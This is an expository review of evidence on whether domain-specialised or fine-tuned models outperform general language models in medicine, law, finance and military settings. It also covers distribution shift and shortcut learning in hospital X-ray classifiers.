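The general models performed better in all three stages. In the clinicians' stage, three raters scored each answer from 1 to 4 on correctness, completeness, safety and clarity. The team also included the AI summaries that appear in Google Search. Six systems each answered 100 questions, which produced 1,800 sets of ratings.

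Raters could add notes, and the team later sorted the notes on low-scoring answers by type of error. The table gives the average scores and some of the error counts:

| System | Average score | Factual errors | Incomplete content | Disorganised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.62 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.54 | 3 | 8 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.52 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| Google AI Overview | 3.27 | 7 | 15 | 0 |
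| OpenEvidence | 3.24 | 4 | 15 | 13 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 3.17 | 2 | 8 | 1 |

The only statistically significant differences were between the three general models and the other three systems. Each of the twelve clinicians also ranked the general models above the clinical products. They agreed less closely on individual answers, although their scores were within one point of each other about 90% of the time.

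The general models' lead is weak evidence that they have more medical knowledge. OpenEvidence received four notes about factual errors, one more than GPT-5.2 or Claude, but many more about missing content and poor organisation. These counts are rough because the notes were optional and the researchers chose the categories afterwards. OpenEvidence's lowest score was 2.84, for clarity, and the researchers concluded that its weakness was communication rather than knowledge. The systems also did not differ significantly in how often raters flagged harmful content or hallucinations. UpToDate refused to answer 19% of the questions, while Google refused 6% and the other systems 1% to 3%.

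#### Objections and replies

One reviewer objected that an OpenAI model had graded answers from another OpenAI model on an OpenAI benchmark. The authors replaced the single grader with the panel of three models, but the reviewer pointed out that these were also among the systems being tested. The authors agreed and said readers should treat the clinicians' ratings as the main evidence and HealthBench as supplementary.

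Both reviewers worried that the general models had seen the public questions in training. But the general models also led on the hospital's questions, which they could not have seen because those had never been public. On the public tests, the team had also collected some of the products' answers between September and November 2025, months before it queried the general models in February 2026. It avoided this gap on the hospital's questions by querying the products again that February.

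The systems also ran under different conditions. The team reached the general models through a programming interface, with web search switched on, but typed its questions to the clinical products into a browser, where the products might have had hidden instructions or length limits. The authors replied that the products offered no other access. When the reviewer suggested matching the length or format of the answers, they declined because both affect how useful an answer is to a clinician.

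OpenEvidence demanded a retraction. According to Spichak, the company alleged that the researchers had asked for access to its system to build a competing product, and that the paper appeared after it refused. Eric Oermann, the study's senior researcher, replied that the team stood by its results and had disclosed its relevant interests under the journal's rules. UpToDate complained that the sample was small and that nobody could reproduce the study. The team had published its scoring guide and some sample questions, but not the full set of questions.

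Marzyeh Ghassemi, an MIT researcher who was not involved in the study, told Spichak that clinicians might favour the general models for their more fluent writing. She and Adam Rodman, another outside expert, still considered the comparison on real questions the most convincing part of the study.

#### What the products can reveal about training

The main limitation is that neither company has published its product's training data or base model. Each product may be a general model with medical retrieval and instructions added, or a model with a great deal of medical training. It may also use a smaller model to save money. The authors acknowledged that they could not determine why the products did worse. Because the study compares whole products, it cannot show whether medical training data help or harm.

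Results also depend on where the questions come from. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, Feng and colleagues (2026) used 620 questions that physicians had submitted to OpenEvidence and 187 from HealthBench. They asked 149 physicians to compare OpenEvidence's answers with those of Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, and matched each physician to questions in their specialty. OpenEvidence did better than the other models on every dimension, according to iatroX's *OpenEvidence vs ChatGPT and the Frontier Models*. Spichak, apparently describing the same study, notes that OpenEvidence helped develop and carry out the data collection and paid the physicians.

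Each study drew its questions from users of one of the competing types of system. Clinicians may send each system the questions they expect it to handle well. Rodman, for example, uses OpenEvidence to look up a drug dose but takes a difficult case to a general model. This could explain part of the disagreement even if both groups of raters judged fairly. One of the *Nature Medicine* reviewers also pointed to a clinical safety benchmark, NOHARM, on which a specialised model narrowly beat the best general one.

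Results in law are similarly close. In October 2025, the benchmarking company Vals AI tested ChatGPT and three legal products, Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage, on 200 questions about US law, according to Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out*. Briefly's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* reports that all four scored higher than a group of lawyers and within four points of each other, with the legal products slightly ahead overall. The largest legal research companies did not take part.

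### Thomson, a legal model with a general base

Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal database Westlaw and the news agency Reuters, launched a model called Thomson in August 2026. Its developers have published far more about its training than the makers of the clinical products have about theirs. *Thomson*, the company's technical report by Chen, Parker and colleagues, describes each stage of training and gives scores for the general model they started from. The results below come from the company unless another source is named.

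A joint laboratory of Thomson Reuters and Imperial College London started with Qwen3.5, a general model with 397 billion parameters from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen3.5 is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download its weights. The team first adjusted the model's political and social values to produce Snowdon. It then continued Snowdon's pretraining on 200 billion tokens, which the team had selected from a pool of more than 19 trillion.

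Roughly a third of the 200 billion tokens came from the company's own documents, such as court opinions, contracts, legal guidance and news. Another third was machine-written versions of those documents, many in the form of lessons or questions and answers. The rest was general text, code and mathematics, which the team included to limit forgetting. At the launch, however, the company's head of foundational research said that this stage used only the company's content, according to LawSites' *Thomson Reuters Launches Thomson, Its Own Proprietary LLM* (2026).

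The model then went through two more kinds of training. In preference training, it learned from pairs of better and worse answers, many of which the team had built from company documents. In reinforcement learning, it wrote answers and research reports, and software rewarded it for qualities such as completeness and accurate citations.

The final training run cost less than $450,000 in computing, but the whole project cost about $40 million, including staff, legal experts and earlier experiments. A company could repeat the final run cheaply only after paying for the research that made it work.

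#### Merging old and new weights

Continued pretraining on ordinary documents can damage a chat model's ability to follow instructions and reason. The team tried gentler training, with smaller adjustments to the weights or fewer tokens. This reduced the forgetting, but it reduced what the model gained in the target fields by about as much. The team got better results by averaging the model's weights from before and after the training:

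merged weight = m × new weight + (1 − m) × old weight

Here m is the share given to the new model. With m at 0.3, a weight that was 0.50 before continued pretraining and 0.70 afterwards becomes 0.56 in the merged model. The team tried training runs of 20 to 200 billion tokens and many values of m, then gave every version the same amount of preference training and reinforcement learning. Heavy training followed by a merge with a smaller m worked best.

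As a control, the team gave the same later training to a model that had skipped continued pretraining. The gently trained versions were no better than this control on professional or general tests, but the best merged versions beat it on both. This is direct evidence that the added text was useful, but it does not isolate the effect of the legal text, because a third of the mixture was general and the control received less training overall. Chen and colleagues report these results in standardised units, which cannot be converted into percentage points of accuracy.

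#### Exam questions and legal work

The technical report gives scores for Qwen3.5, Snowdon and the finished model, so it is possible to see roughly where the gains arose. The table shows selected legal tests, with two general models for comparison. Scores are percentages:

| Test | Qwen3.5 | Snowdon | Thomson | Claude Opus 4.8 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bar exam questions | 86.8 | 88.0 | 90.8 | 94.7 | 95.9 |
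| Law school exam questions (LEXam) | 83.5 | 79.8 | 82.9 | 93.9 | 91.0 |
| Legal reasoning (LegalBench) | 78.8 | 82.8 | 82.3 | 81.8 | 84.3 |
| Contracts (ContractScrub) | 40.9 | 55.4 | 56.3 | 61.7 | 59.6 |
| Long legal assignments (Harvey) | 70.6 | 56.3 | 85.7 | 86.9 | 55.5 |
| Average of all ten legal categories | 73.3 | 72.7 | 78.4 | 78.3 | 75.6 |

Thomson's average legal score is five points higher than Qwen3.5's and level with Claude Opus 4.8's. But the gains in legal knowledge are small. Thomson scored four points higher than Qwen3.5 on the bar exam and slightly lower on the law school questions, and the other two general models beat it on both. On LegalBench and ContractScrub, Snowdon already showed nearly all the improvement before the company added its legal text.

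The smaller, 35-billion-parameter version of Thomson shows the same pattern. Its score on the bar exam rose from 80.1 to 83.4, but Snowdon's smaller version had already reached 83.1. The smaller Thomson's score on the law school questions fell from 75.8 to 72.2.

After the Snowdon stage, Thomson improved most clearly on long assignments from Harvey, a legal AI company, which require a model to plan and complete a piece of legal work in many steps. The team had trained Thomson specifically for long research tasks. Much of the gain may therefore come from practice at this kind of work. Thomson also lost some ability outside its field, with its coding score falling from 43.9 to 39.9.

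LawSites' *Thomson Reuters Says Its Homegrown AI Model Now Rivals the Frontier Labs* (2026) called Thomson a notable achievement for its size and cost but considered the results more mixed than the company's headline suggested. Gemini and GPT-5.5 both beat Thomson on LegalBench, the best-known legal test. Thomson Reuters has also published two different scores for the model on PRBench Legal Hard, a set of difficult professional questions. On its website, the company gives the score as 35.2% and says that this beats every frontier model tested. Its technical report gives 31.6%, just 0.1 points above Claude Opus 4.8.

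#### What lawyers preferred

The company also ran a blind test with 35 attorney editors, who wrote 3,035 tasks, about two thirds of them legal. For each task, they compared Thomson's answer with that of one of five general models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra, which are among the newest general models in any of the comparisons here. On legal tasks, the editors preferred Thomson 54% to 64% of the time and the general model 26% to 33% of the time. The rest were ties.

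Thomson could search legal databases and Reuters news, while the general models had web search. The editors rated its legal answers 5 to 10 points higher for completeness than the general models', on a scale of 0 to 100. For legal soundness, the differences ranged from 1.2 points in favour of GPT-5.6 Sol to 2.4 points in favour of Thomson over Claude Opus 4.8. As with the clinical products, the editors' preference had more to do with completeness than correctness.

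To measure how much the tools contributed, the team compared the full system with versions that lacked some of them. On legal tasks, the full system beat a version with only news search by 57% to 24%. But it won 41% of the comparisons against the model alone and lost 40%. News search may have distracted the model from legal questions, or the differences in instructions may have affected the results. The team could have learned more about the effect of training by also comparing the model alone with the general models.

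Two law professors also tried Thomson before its launch, and Thomson Reuters quoted them in its announcement. One of them, Jonathan Choi of Washington University, asked Thomson, ChatGPT and Claude corporate tax questions. The Next Web's *Thomson Reuters built its own model on a Chinese open base* reports that all three answered correctly, but that Choi preferred Thomson's responses because they linked to legal treatises. When Thomson launched, the company's legal assistant, CoCounsel, still relied mostly on Claude.

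### When specialised training still adds knowledge

Specialised training can add the most when the base model has never seen the text. Paywalled legal guidance and editorial notes are therefore better candidates than public medical papers, as are texts about events after the base model's training ended. Thomson's control experiment suggests that such material can help, but only with heavy training and a way to restore the abilities that this training damages.

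Retrieval may provide most of the benefit of a model built for a profession. Thomson Reuters (2026) compared its model Thomson with general models on 53 legal research questions, giving Thomson access to Westlaw and other company sources and the general models access to the web. According to the company, Thomson's reports were more complete and better supported. In the technical report, every model used the same research tools on a set of 53 legal questions, and Thomson scored 88.9% while the unmodified Qwen3.5 scored 87.3%. Thomson's reports were more complete, but its citations supported its claims slightly less often. With only 53 questions, the 1.6-point gap could easily be due to chance.

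Some of the apparent gain in knowledge may also come from better use of what the base model already knew. Chen and colleagues had Qwen3.5 write three answers to each question and then combine them into a fourth. This raised its average on four groups of tests, three of them legal, from 65.1% to 71.2%. Thomson scored 71.9% with a single answer. Qwen3.5 closed about nine tenths of the gap without new training data, so missing legal knowledge can explain only a small part of it. Thomson still needs much less computation to reach that level, since it answers only once.

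A specialised model also has to keep up with general ones. Chen and colleagues estimate that their training was worth up to seven months of progress by the leading AI companies. To keep such a lead, a company has to repeat the training on newer base models, and Thomson Reuters (2026) says it has already changed Thomson's base model many times. None of these comparisons includes a general model released after August 2026, so any narrow lead may already be gone.

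A strong general model with good retrieval is therefore the natural starting point for questions with answers in public textbooks, papers or court decisions. Specialised training is easier to justify when the model must recognise patterns across many private documents, such as when predicting readmission from hospital notes, because retrieving a few documents will not reveal the pattern. Some of the NYU researchers who ran the clinical comparison also worked on Lang1, the model trained on hospital and web text, and they argue that general models are not clinical enough for hospital operations.

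## When do an organisation's own records beat a general model?

An organisation's own records beat a general model when the task depends on outcomes or judgments that the organisation has recorded and nobody has published. A hospital's records show which patients returned, and an investment firm's records show which articles its investors found worth reading. Most of the measured gain comes from fine-tuning on these labelled cases, and pretraining on the organisation's documents usually adds less. The advantage is smallest for tasks that a model can already do fairly well from public knowledge, such as predicting which patients will die.

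### Reading hospital notes

*Do We Still Need Clinical Language Models?* compared 12 models, with 220 million to 175 billion parameters, on three tasks built from notes at one Boston hospital. It dates from 2023, when GPT-3 was still a leading general model. In MedNLI, a model reads a sentence from a patient's note and decides whether a doctor's statement follows from it, contradicts it or does neither. In RadQA, it finds the answer to a doctor's question in a radiology report. In CLIP, it labels the sentences in a discharge summary that call for follow-up, such as an appointment or a laboratory test.

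The researchers fine-tuned ten of the models. They gave the other two, including GPT-3, solved examples in the prompt. The table shows a selection, with accuracy for MedNLI and F1 scores for the other tasks:

| Model | Parameters | Main pretraining text | MedNLI | RadQA | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 345 million | General | 85.2 | 68.4 | 79.3 |
| BioClinRoBERTa | 345 million | Biomedical papers, some hospital notes | 90.0 | 75.9 | 80.5 |
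| GatorTron | 345 million | Hospital notes | 88.3 | 75.9 | 79.1 |
| PubMedGPT | 2.7 billion | Biomedical papers | 87.0 | 69.8 | 81.9 |
| T5-XL | 3 billion | General | 86.9 | 72.9 | 78.0 |
| GPT-3, given examples | 175 billion | Undisclosed | 80.5 | 61.9 | 15.4 |

Every fine-tuned model beat GPT-3, which was about 500 times as large as GatorTron. GPT-3's very low score on CLIP came partly from how the dataset was labelled. A bare heading such as "Discharge Instructions:" counts as a follow-up sentence if the next sentence contains follow-up information. A fine-tuned model can learn that convention from the labels, but a model that sees only a few examples will probably miss it. The small models overtook GPT-3 on this task with five labelled discharge summaries. On RadQA, GPT-3 beat the small clinical models only when those models had 49 labelled questions to learn from, and not when they had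 more.

The clearest evidence about hospital text comes from comparing two models with the same design and similar amounts of computation. Researchers trained a new version of T5-Base, a general model with 220 million parameters, from random weights on the Boston hospital's notes. The new model scored higher than the original by 3.7 points on MedNLI, 4.8 on RadQA and 2.6 on CLIP. However, T5-XL, a general model nearly 14 times as large, beat it on MedNLI and RadQA. The test tasks came from the same database as the training notes, so the training and test text matched about as closely as a developer can manage.

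GPT-3 is a poor guide to what general models can do now, but a comparison between two of the specialised models is still useful. GatorTron scored ten points lower than PubMedGPT on the US medical licensing exam, yet beat it on two of the three tasks with hospital notes. A model that is better at passing exams can therefore be worse at reading clinicians' shorthand.

### Predicting what happens to patients

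In those three tasks, the answer was somewhere in the text. When a hospital wants to predict readmission, the answer does not exist yet. Jiang and colleagues used 668,331 notes from NYU Langone to build five tasks, four of which ask about future events:

| Task | Note | Possible answers |
|---|---|---|
| Readmission | Discharge | Back within 30 days, or not |
| Death in hospital | Admission | Died during the stay, or not |
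| Length of stay | Admission | 0–2 days, 3 days, 4–5 days, or longer |
| Insurance denial | Admission | Insurer at first refused to pay, or not |
| Chronic illness | Admission | One of five ranges on a standard score |

The team used the tasks to test Lang1, its family of models with 100 million, 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. During pretraining, the team sampled equally from 80 billion tokens of hospital text and 627 billion tokens of web text. The 1-billion-parameter model trained on 314.5 billion tokens, which amounted to about two passes through the hospital text but only a quarter of the web text.

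Without fine-tuning, all the models did poorly on four of the five tasks, with AUROCs ranging from 36.6%, which is worse than guessing, to 71.7%. They included general models such as GPT-4o and the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek R1, models with high scores on medical exam questions, and Lang1. The exception was predicting death in hospital, where the best AUROC was 94.2%.

After fine-tuning, the 1-billion-parameter Lang1 beat the best of these zero-shot results on every task. Its lead was 1.7 points for deaths and 23.7 points for insurance denials. The team also fine-tuned two general models on the same labels, Llama 3.2 1B, which is about the same size as Lang1, and a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama. Lang1 beat them by 3.6 to 6.8 points. All the test notes were from 2024, after Lang1's training data ended.

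The set-up favoured Lang1 in some ways. The team cut notes to their first 512 tokens for fine-tuning, to match the older NYUTron, although the average discharge note was about 1,000 words and the larger general models could have processed all of it. The team also lacked the memory to fine-tune all of the 70-billion-parameter model, so it used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. Llama 3.2 1B is the fairest comparison because it did not need LoRA and had no advantage in size.

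### Gains from fine-tuning and from hospital text

Jiang and colleagues tested Lang1 repeatedly during pretraining, before any fine-tuning. Its scores on science and biomedical reading questions rose steadily, but its AUROC on the hospital tasks stayed close to 50% or below. Pretraining on millions of notes did not by itself teach the model to predict what would happen to patients.

The researchers also fine-tuned a model from random weights, without any pretraining. Even with all 362,259 labelled notes, it scored 7.0 points lower than the fully pretrained Lang1 at predicting readmission. That gap reflects the value of pretraining on hospital and web text together, so Lang1's lead of 3.6 to 6.8 points over fine-tuned general models is a better estimate of what the hospital text added.

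For insurance denials, Lang1 beat the best zero-shot model by 23.7 points and fine-tuned general models by at most 6.8. A general model fine-tuned on the hospital's labels must therefore have beaten the best zero-shot model by about 17 points or more, which implies that fine-tuning explains most of Lang1's lead. For deaths, by the same arithmetic, the fine-tuned general models did about two points worse than the best zero-shot model, so a hospital could have skipped the training and used a stronger general model.

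Hospital pretraining gave Lang1 its largest advantage over general models of similar scale when labelled examples were scarce, and *Do We Still Need Clinical Language Models?* reports the same pattern on RadQA and CLIP. Pretraining the 1-billion-parameter Lang1 cost about $180,000 in computing at commercial prices. A hospital with hundreds of thousands of labelled cases may do better to fine-tune a general model first, then decide whether closing the remaining gap is worth that much.

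Labels for one task can also help with another. Fine-tuning Lang1 on readmission improved its predictions on the other four tasks. Training on deaths improved predictions of length of stay, but training on length of stay did not improve predictions of deaths. The team's medical collaborators suggested that patients who die tend to have either very short or very long stays, whereas a long stay does little to predict whether a patient will die.

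#### Evidence from coded records

A more recent experiment also suggests that local outcomes are important. In *Evaluating Pretrained Language Semantics for Structured EHR Prediction Tasks*, Gupta, Delaney and Russo (2026) used coded records from the Boston hospital, such as diagnoses, drugs and test results. They replaced each code with its plain-English description. They then continued the pretraining of Mistral-7B, a general model with 7 billion parameters, on the resulting histories and fine-tuned it on each outcome.

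The table compares the adapted model with Mistral before training and with two models trained only on the hospital's codes. The first of these, XGBoost, builds decision trees from counts of each code. The second is a small neural network that reads the codes in order. The scores are AUROCs in percent:

| Task | Mistral, zero-shot | XGBoost | Small network, codes only | Adapted Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
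| Death in intensive care | 55.9 | 81.7 | 86.6 | 88.7 |
| Return to intensive care | 53.9 | 71.3 | 77.3 | 79.4 |
| Death in hospital | 62.7 | 86.8 | 91.1 | 93.2 |
| Readmission within 30 days | 52.8 | 74.2 | 76.5 | 77.5 |

Although XGBoost cannot interpret text, it beat the zero-shot language model by 17 to 26 points because it was trained on the hospital's outcomes. Mistral's general knowledge became useful only after Mistral was trained on those outcomes too. When Gupta and colleagues left out either the continued pretraining or the full fine-tuning, scores fell on all four tasks. Scores also fell when they replaced the descriptions with meaningless identifiers, so the model was using its prior knowledge of the words.

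That knowledge helped only modestly, though. The small network, trained without any general text, came within about two points of the adapted Mistral on every task and took 9 milliseconds per patient instead of 301. A hospital may therefore not need a language model for coded records.

### Lang1 at a second hospital

Jiang and colleagues also tested Lang1 on intensive care records from the Boston hospital, using three of the tasks: readmission, death and length of stay. They fine-tuned one copy of the model on NYU's labels and another on Boston's, then tested both in Boston. On readmission, the copy fine-tuned on NYU's labels scored 1.2 points lower. Across the three tasks, the differences ranged from 0.4 to 1.8 points and were roughly within the margin of error.

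Llama 3.2 1B scored 2.5 to 6.4 points higher in Boston when trained on NYU's labels than when trained on Boston's, probably because NYU had 8.6 times as many labelled cases of readmission. This gain disappeared when the team cut NYU's set to the same size as Boston's. Lang1 scored 0.6 to 9.6 points higher than Llama across both sets of labels.

Some of what a model learns from one hospital's outcomes therefore applies to other hospitals, so a hospital with few labels of its own could benefit from a model fine-tuned elsewhere. The evidence is encouraging but limited, as it comes only from intensive care at one other US hospital.

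### An investment firm's judgment

Private labels can also record the judgement of an organisation's experts. Bridgewater, a hedge fund, wanted a model to sort the documents its investors receive every day. Its researchers used a training service from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, which published the results in June 2026. *Learning to Replicate Expert Judgment in Financial Tasks* covers six tasks. In three, the model judges whether a document is relevant, such as whether a central bank's statement signals the direction of interest rates. In the others, it separates new analysis from boilerplate in research documents and emails.

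Whether a news article is relevant depends on what Bridgewater's investors care about. They considered an article about Donald Trump's claim to Greenland irrelevant, but one about his threat of new tariffs on China relevant. News of a small company's stock market launch does not interest the firm, even though it is financial news, because the firm invests based on how whole economies perform.

Bridgewater first bought labels from outside contractors who were not experts. Many of the labels were wrong, and models trained on them did poorly. To find the errors without having its investors check every document, the team trained a model on the contractors' labels and had it label the same documents. Investors then reviewed only the cases where the model and the contractors disagreed. This method misses any errors that the model has learned to repeat.

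#### The training method

The team started with Qwen3-235B, an open-weight general model, and trained it by reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers for the same document, and training reinforces those with above-average rewards. If two of four answers earn a reward of 1 and the others 0, the average is 0.5, so the good answers get an advantage of +0.5 and the bad ones −0.5.

The full method also compares the model with a teacher, which is an earlier version of the same model:

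adjusted reward = reward − β × average(log p_model − log p_teacher)

advantage = adjusted reward − average adjusted reward

p_model and p_teacher are the probabilities that the current model and the teacher give to each token of the answer, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty limits how far the model drifts from a version that already works. Every 20 steps, the current model becomes the new teacher only if it has reached a new best score on validation data.

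| System | Average accuracy on the six tasks |
|---|---|
| General models, simple prompt | About 50% |
| Best general model, best prompt | 78.2% |
| Qwen3-235B before training | 44.8% |
| Qwen3-235B after standard reinforcement learning | 73.5% |
| Qwen3-235B after the full method | 84.7% |

The final model made 29.8% fewer errors than the best general model, and each task cost 13.8 times less to run. It also exceeded the 80% accuracy investors expected of a system they could trust.

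This result depended on the training method as well as on good labels. After standard reinforcement learning, the model was still almost five points behind the best general model. The full method combined the teacher with a different loss function and a schedule that took one batch from each task in turn. Removing any one of these three parts lowered accuracy to between 72% and 75%. A firm with equally good labels but a less careful method could easily have concluded that fine-tuning was not worthwhile.

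Prompts written by Bridgewater's experts also raised the general models' scores from about 50% to the mid-70s, so the experts could put much of their judgment into words. Bridgewater's *Learning to Replicate Expert Judgment in Financial Tasks*, the hedge fund's own version of the post, attributes the trained model's success to labels that reflect investors' taste, rather than to public financial text alone. The team reports no additional pretraining on financial documents, which fits that explanation.

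The developers ran the tests themselves, and The Decoder's *GPT and Claude failed Bridgewater's finance tests* notes that both companies have a commercial interest in the result. The developers also did not publish the number of test documents, which makes the 6.5-point lead hard to judge. GPT-5.4, the newest GPT model they name, cost 43% more than GPT-5.2 and was only slightly more accurate, so they doubted that newer general models would soon catch up.

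### Military documents

EdgeRunner AI, which makes AI systems for military use, trained a model on documents rather than on outcomes or expert judgments. *EdgeRunner 20B* (FitzGerald, Lazaridis and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company fine-tuned gpt-oss-20b on 1.6 million questions and answers drawn from military documents and websites. gpt-oss-20b is an open-weight OpenAI model small enough to run on a laptop. To make the dataset, one language model summarised each document, another wrote questions and answers about it, and a third approved, corrected or rejected them.

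The company compared its model with GPT-5 on four tests, at three settings for how long the models reason before answering. "Win" and "loss" refer to EdgeRunner 20B and mark differences that chance is unlikely to explain:

| Test | Questions | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combat arms, mainly infantry | 180 | Tie | Tie | Win |
| Combat medicine | 446 | Tie | Tie | Loss |
| Cyber operations | 142 | Tie | Tie | Tie |
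| General military knowledge | 5,000 | Loss | Win | Win |

EdgeRunner 20B did much worse than GPT-5 in combat medicine, making about 70% more errors at the high setting. In the general test, it made about 5% more errors at the low setting and about 5% fewer at the medium and high settings. Several of the ties are inconclusive because the tests were small. In cyber operations at the medium setting, for example, EdgeRunner 20B made 39% more errors, but the test had only 142 questions, so the difference could be due to chance.

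The tests may also have favoured EdgeRunner. FitzGerald and colleagues produced three of them by adapting the process that had generated the training questions. They removed close duplicates, and three US Army officers checked the results, but the style of the questions may still have suited their model. A former Army cyber expert wrote the cyber test from scratch, and EdgeRunner 20B did not win on it at any setting. Another language model graded all the answers. The company keeps the questions and absolute scores secret for national security reasons, although US military members and civil servants can ask to audit them.

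The training did little damage to general abilities. In 18 comparisons on public tests of science, mathematics and other skills, the model was significantly worse than the original gpt-oss-20b only once. However, the main military results do not include the original model, so they do not show how much the training helped. As with Bridgewater's study, the developers were testing their own product. Their results are good evidence that a small model can come close to GPT-5 on this material, but much weaker evidence that it can surpass GPT-5.

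### Public knowledge and private answers

These results are compatible with general models doing well on professional questions, as they did when they beat two clinical products in the NYU comparison. Public text covers medicine and finance at length, but it does not record which patients returned to NYU Langone or which articles Bridgewater's investors considered important. Even a model with excellent professional knowledge therefore lacks the information that links a particular document to its outcome.

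The pattern of Lang1's gains across tasks supports this explanation. Fine-tuning on local outcomes improved predictions of death very little, and the signs that a patient is dying are well known to medicine. It most improved predictions of insurance denials, which probably depend on each insurer's rules and on how the hospital documents its care. EdgeRunner's mixed results also fit this explanation, because some of its training text came from websites that a general model could also have been trained on.

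Organisations deciding which data to collect will therefore get more use from an archive of documents if the documents are linked to outcomes. A hospital that wants to predict insurance denials, for example, needs to link its notes to the insurers' decisions before it trains a model.

### Examples and retrieved records

Fine-tuning requires many labelled cases and the skill to run the training. Putting a few past cases in a general model's prompt would be easier, if the model could learn from them. One method is to retrieve the records of similar patients and show the model what happened to them. An earlier study of brain cancer patients reported that five such cases raised the AUROC from 74.2% to 81.3%. *Similar patients make language models predict death less often, not better* (Zhan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested the method more strictly on patients with 11 types of cancer.

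They asked Qwen3-8B, a general model with 8 billion parameters, whether each patient would die within 90 days of leaving hospital. The model read either the discharge summary alone or the summary after five other patients' summaries and outcomes. The researchers chose those five patients either for their similarity or at random. They also tested two wordings of the question without examples, because the earlier method had changed the wording and added examples at the same time. The table shows averages across the 11 cancers, and about 16% of the patients actually died:

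| Prompt | AUROC | Accuracy | Predicted to die |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary alone, original wording | 82.8% | 46.9% | 69% |
| Summary alone, matched wording | 85.8% | 75.1% | 36% |
| With five random patients | 80.9% | 82.7% | 18% |
| With five similar patients | 81.8% | 82.8% | 18% |
| Summary alone, matched wording, fitted threshold | 85.8% | 86.5% | 9% |

Giving the model examples of other patients raised its accuracy but made it worse at ranking patients by risk. It predicted far too many deaths without examples, and adding several, mostly of patients who had survived, made it predict death less often, whether or not those patients resembled the one being assessed. Predicting survival for everyone would have been right 83.6% of the time, slightly more often than the model was with examples.

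Zhan and colleagues also tried a better retrieval system, which recovered about half of the loss in AUROC. A model with 32 billion parameters still did best without examples. Shortening the records to summaries removed most of the loss, so long prompts were probably part of the problem. Adding examples did not improve on using the patient's own note alone in any version. Five cases are also far fewer than the 362,259 that Lang1 learned from.

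Zhan and colleagues used the hospital's records of past outcomes to choose a threshold, the risk score above which the system should predict death. This raised accuracy to 86.5% without any change to the model or its prompt. A hospital could choose its own threshold in the same way with a few hundred labelled cases.

Threshold placement also complicates other reports that general models fail at clinical prediction. In *ReMedi* (2026), prompted models appear to predict deaths and readmissions little better than chance, while fine-tuned models do much better. With a simple prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 99.6% of the patients who died and 99.2% of those who survived, for an accuracy of 49.3%. A model that ranks patients fairly well can still produce such a result if its threshold is badly placed, and accuracy alone doesn't show whether the problem is the ranking or the threshold.

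Retrieving more of the patient's own history does not necessarily solve the problem either. The untrained Mistral in Gupta and colleagues' experiment had the patient's coded history in its prompt and still scored between 52.8% and 62.7%. But Mistral is a small model, and lists of coded events are harder to interpret than a doctor's summary. None of these hospital experiments tested a leading general model from 2026 with a patient's full notes, so current general models may trail by less than Lang1's competitors did on tasks such as predicting insurance denial.

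## What happens when a narrowly trained model meets a new setting?

A narrowly trained model usually loses accuracy in a new setting, and in the worst cases it does little better than guessing. The size of the loss depends on what has changed and which patterns the model learned in training. More varied training data reduces the loss, largely because fewer settings are then new to the model. A narrow model can still be a good choice if its owner defines the setting where it will be used, tests it there and notices when that setting changes.

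### Three kinds of distribution shift

New data can differ from the training data in the inputs, in how common each outcome is, or in how the inputs relate to the outcome. Hospitals provide examples of all three.

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from three US health systems. The average patient was 63 years old at Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and 47 at the Clinical Center of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), a government research hospital. This age difference is a change in the inputs. A given X-ray might support the same diagnosis at either hospital, but a model trained at NIH would have had less training on X-rays of older patients.

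Pneumonia was also far more common in the Mount Sinai X-rays (34.2%) than in the NIH ones (1.2%), although part of that gap may come from labelling, since different software extracted the diagnoses at each hospital. Suppose a detector flags 80% of patients with pneumonia and 10% of those without it. Among 1,000 Mount Sinai patients, it would flag 274 of the 342 with pneumonia and 66 of the others, so 81% of its warnings would be right. Among 1,000 NIH patients, it would flag about 10 of the 12 with pneumonia and 99 of the others, so only 9% would be right. Its AUROC would be the same at both hospitals, because AUROC does not depend on how common the disease is.

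In the third kind of shift, the same input goes with a different outcome. Sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, is hard to define, and hospitals differ in when they bill for it, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. The same patient record could therefore count as a sepsis case at one hospital but not at another. A model that learned the first hospital's billing practices would misclassify that record at the second.

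A model's setting can also change at the same site, because patients and treatments change over time. *Assessment of a deep learning model for COVID-19 classification on chest radiographs* reports AUROCs of 73% to 78% on a model's original test X-rays and 65% to 67% on a larger, more recent set. The researchers considered immunisation, age, sex and disease severity as possible reasons for the difference.

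### How pneumonia detectors learned to recognise hospitals

Shortcut learning occurs when a model relies on a clue that goes along with the right answer in the training data but has no necessary connection to it. Zech and colleagues found a clear case. They trained image networks to detect pneumonia on X-rays from NIH, from Mount Sinai or from both, and kept Indiana University's X-rays for testing. The scores are AUROCs in percent:

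| Trained on | Tested at NIH | Tested at Mount Sinai | Tested at Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 75.0 | 69.5 | 72.5 |
| Mount Sinai | 71.7 | 80.2 | 75.6 |
| Both | 73.3 | 80.5 | 81.5 |

When the researchers pooled the NIH and Mount Sinai test X-rays, the model trained on both hospitals' data scored 93.1%, much higher than its score at either hospital alone. A model could score higher on the pooled test by telling the hospitals apart, because about 91% of the pneumonia cases came from Mount Sinai and about 80% of the other X-rays came from NIH. A program that rated every Mount Sinai patient more likely to have pneumonia than every NIH patient, without using any information about the lungs, scored 86.1%.

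A network trained to name the hospital where an X-ray was taken was right for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai X-rays. Useful clues included the markers that technicians place on an X-ray to show left and right.

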